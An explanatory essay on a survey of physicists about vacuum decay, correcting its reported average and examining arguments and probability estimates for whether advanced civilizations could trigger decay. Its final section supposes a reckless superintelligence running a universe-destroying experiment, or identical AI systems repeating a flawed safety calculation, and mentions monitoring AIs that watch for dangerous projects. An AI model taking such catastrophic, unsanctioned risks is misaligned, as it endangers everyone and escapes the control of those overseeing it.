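Stone and colleagues approached 105 researchers chosen for their publications on vacuum decay or their expertise in related physics. Of the 20 who replied, 17 had published on vacuum decay and 10 were professors. None could see the others' answers.

For the first question, the physicists estimated the probability, from 0 to 100 percent, that the apparent vacuum is "in fact only metastable, so that vacuum decay is physically possible". The average was 45.6 percent, but the replies fell into three groups. Seven physicists answered between 70 and 95 percent, six answered 50 percent, and seven answered between 0 and 10 percent.

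The experts disagreed less about the physics than about how far to trust it. Fourteen explained that the Standard Model predicts a metastable vacuum, and 13 of those added that the model is probably wrong, incomplete or unreliable at such high energies. Six of the 13 concluded that the prediction was probably false and gave low answers. Three used the model anyway, as the best theory available, and gave high answers. The other four thought no prediction was possible. Many who answered 50 percent therefore meant "unknown" rather than "as likely as not".

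For the second question, the physicists were asked to assume a metastable vacuum and estimate how likely it was that decay "could reliably be induced (purposefully or accidentally) with arbitrarily advanced technology". Eleven answered 0 percent, five between 90 and 100 percent, and one 10 percent. Another answered 50 percent but called the question pure speculation. The paper does not describe the other two answers.

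The published average of 18.8 percent is inconsistent with these counts. Five answers of at least 90 add up to at least 450, and the answers of 10 and 50 bring the total to at least 510. If both missing answers were zero, the average for the 20 people would be at least 25.5 percent. If those two people skipped the question, it would be at least 28 percent.

The paper reports a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers spread, of 42 percentage points, which suggests that the mistake is in the average. Answers between 0 and 100 with an average of 18.8 could not have a standard deviation much above 40, whereas the reported counts give one between about 39 and 45.

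Even a corrected average would match almost nobody's answer, since most respondents chose one extreme or the other. The median answer was zero. *Vacuum Decay*, a forum post by Stone, Wright and Saleh about the same survey, reports that the average rose to 36.3 percent among respondents who had published on the subject and rated their own answers highly. The rise is smaller when measured from the corrected average than from 18.8 percent.

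### How much the answers can show

With so few replies, chance could have changed the result considerably. If the 20 physicists were a random sample of a large group, the share of that group who would answer zero could plausibly be from 34 to 74 percent, and the share who would answer 90 percent or more from 11 to 47 percent.

Of the 105 researchers, 85 did not reply, so the respondents were not a random sample. Depending on what those 85 believed, between 10 and 91 percent of the whole group would answer zero. The survey also missed physicists in China, who could not open the online form.

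Some researchers declined because they feared the press would use the results to suggest that existing colliders are dangerous. One respondent wrote that the survey reminded them of people who had claimed CERN would make a black hole and destroy the Earth. Stone and colleagues suspect that fear of such press coverage also led some respondents to give lower estimates, probably without realising it, which would make the average too low. But if the researchers who declined also thought artificial decay impossible, their absence would have made the average too high. The survey can't show which effect was larger.

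The word "reliably" in the second question also limits what we can infer about safety from the answers. A collider with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everything each year would not reliably cause vacuum decay, but few people would call it safe. A physicist could therefore answer zero and still oppose building such a collider.

### "Nature would have done it already"

Four of the 11 physicists who answered zero argued that if vacuum decay could be induced, it would already have happened. Some pointed to the heat of the early universe. Others thought that in 13.7 billion years natural processes must have produced every condition that technology could.

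This argument assumes that anything a builder could do has already happened in nature. That is not true in general, since physicists have cooled atoms to less than a billionth of a degree above absolute zero, far colder than any known place in nature. It is also doubtful for particle collisions, because cosmic rays produce almost only two-particle collisions, and the heat of the early universe would have made the vacuum harder to disturb.

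The cosmic-ray safety argument is therefore strong for an ordinary collider whose energy and number of collisions nature has exceeded. But it provides little evidence about the safety of a machine that prepares an orderly wave of Higgs particles in cold, empty space.

Of the other respondents who answered zero, three said that the energy required is too high or that quantum field theory does not allow artificial decay. The energy objection is weak for the Higgs field, because a critical bubble needs only about 500 joules. Two said that experiments act only locally and could not affect the Higgs vacuum, but vacuum decay only has to start in one place.

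### "Whatever physics allows, enough technology can do"

All five physicists who answered 90 percent or more argued that a determined civilization with arbitrarily advanced technology could do anything the laws of physics allow. If the vacuum is metastable, those laws allow it to decay. Respondents suggested technologies including accelerators with the radius of the Sun, accelerators that reach the Planck energy, and artificial black holes.

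This argument assumes that a builder can produce any state physics allows. General relativity allows a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, but the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms of ordinary matter. A Higgs bubble needs far less material, but nobody knows how to prepare the particles it requires.

Some of the five gave estimates below 100 percent for a similar reason. They thought vacuum decay might be possible but impossible to trigger for beings confined to three dimensions of space and to one place and time. Respondents who accepted that vacuum decay could happen generally expected triggering it to be very difficult, even with the resources of a galaxy.

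Avi Loeb claims in Scientific American that collisions at the Planck energy can trigger vacuum decay. Current calculations suggest that such collisions would not destabilize the Higgs field, whether or not they make a black hole, but Loeb could still be right if an undiscovered field is easier to disturb.

Stone and colleagues think that a better understanding of the universe's past and of the limits on technology might settle which general argument is right. In their survey, they did not ask about either topic in enough detail to settle the question.

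### An estimate of 25 percent

*Destroying the universe* divides the question into steps and gives a probability for each. Its overall figure is the chance that an advanced civilization, possibly with the resources of a galaxy, could deliberately trigger vacuum decay.

| Step | Probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| If the Standard Model holds, the Higgs vacuum is metastable | 90% | Measurements, mainly of the top quark's mass |
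| No new physics at high energies stabilizes it | 80% | Indirect tests and theoretical arguments |
| A civilization could make the coherent Higgs state | 10% | Judgement |
| Tiny black holes cause rapid Higgs decay | 20% | Judgement about disputed calculations |
| A civilization could make those black holes | 30% | Judgement |
| Quantum gravity makes the vacuum metastable in another way | 80% | Theoretical arguments |
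| A civilization could trigger that other kind of decay | 20% | A guess |

The probabilities combine as follows.

1. The chance of a metastable Higgs vacuum is 90 percent of 80 percent, or 72 percent, which the essay rounds to 70.
2. The black-hole method has a 6 percent chance of working, which is 20 percent of 30 percent. The chance that at least one of the two Higgs methods works is 1 − (0.90 × 0.94), or about 15 percent.
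3. Multiplying this by 70 percent gives about 11 percent for the Higgs field, which the essay rounds to 10.
4. For quantum gravity, 80 percent of 20 percent is 16 percent.
5. The chance that at least one kind of decay could be triggered is 1 − (0.89 × 0.84), or about 25 percent.

The last step treats the two kinds of decay as independent, but they may not be, since a civilization skilled enough to trigger one would be more likely to manage the other. The total would be 16 percent if the less likely kind could be triggered only when the other could, and 27 percent if at most one kind could be triggered.

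Only the first probability rests mainly on measurement. For the second, the essay argues that particles able to stabilize the vacuum would usually require a new mass scale, which theorists would have to add without any deeper reason. The essay acknowledges that such arguments are controversial, since the Higgs particle's own mass does not fit them.

The case for another kind of metastability also relies on theory. String theory appears to predict a vast number of possible vacua, nearly all of them metastable. Even familiar substances such as water and cocoa butter have several metastable forms. The author also argues that the very small energy of empty space is easiest to explain if many vacua exist and observers arise only in the few that permit them.

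The author guesses that most theoretical physicists would roughly agree with the 80 percent estimate. The survey gives little support for this, since 13 of the 20 respondents answered 50 percent or less even to its first question, which covered metastability of any kind.

The total depends most on the least certain estimate, a 20 percent chance of triggering decay through quantum gravity. The author gives this figure only "if forced to guess" and knows of no detailed study. Lowering it to 5 percent would reduce the total to about 14 percent, and raising it to 50 percent would increase the total to about 47 percent.

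Recent work could lower one of the Higgs estimates and raise another. The newest black-hole calculations suggest that the probability of rapid decay is below 20 percent. For the coherent state, the essay considers only the harder method, which is to make each Higgs particle in a collision. Strumia's proposal to use polarized electrons could justify an estimate above 10 percent if a full calculation confirmed it.

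The 25 percent estimate does not apply to a civilization with only one star. The essay calls success very unlikely with the resources of the Earth or the solar system. It also leaves out accidents, which could matter more to a civilization that ran colliders out of curiosity.

### A superintelligence's experiments

*Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* considers whether superintelligences could trigger vacuum decay. It groups vacuum decay with other threats to a galactic civilization, including self-replicating spacecraft and faster-than-light travel. The author puts the probability that such threats are real and could destroy a galactic civilization at 20 to 70 percent, "depending on the day". This informal estimate covers the whole group and doesn't give a separate probability for vacuum decay.

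The essay is more useful on the danger of having many independent builders. It quotes Toby Ord's point that a galaxy with 100 billion settled star systems would face 100 billion centuries' worth of such risk every century. To keep the total risk below 1 percent per century, each system would have to keep its own below about one in 10¹³, and a single reckless superintelligence could create a 1 percent risk by itself.

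Similar AI systems at every star might reduce this danger if they all chose to avoid the experiment. The essay treats shared values as one of the strongest reasons for optimism. But identical systems could also repeat the same flawed safety calculation at every star.

A superintelligence might resolve some of the uncertainty before building anything. *Destroying the universe*, for example, predicts that theoretical work will settle whether black holes trigger Higgs decay. Undiscovered fields at the Planck scale are a harder problem, because running the experiment might be the only way to get the evidence needed to judge its safety.

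One precaution in *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* is to stop any civilization from controlling enough resources to cause a disaster. The author supposes that vacuum decay would take at least the energy of a star. That may be true of an inefficient collider, but Strumia's electron beams would need far less. A limit on energy could therefore fail to stop a machine that used such beams, although inspectors might still notice its enormous accelerators.

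Enforcement would create its own risks. Several civilizations could combine their resources, and an enforcer powerful enough to stop them might itself trigger vacuum decay. The essay also discusses Jacob Watts's suggestion of a network of monitoring AIs that would look only for dangerous projects, delete everything else they saw, and alert others, but have little power of their own.
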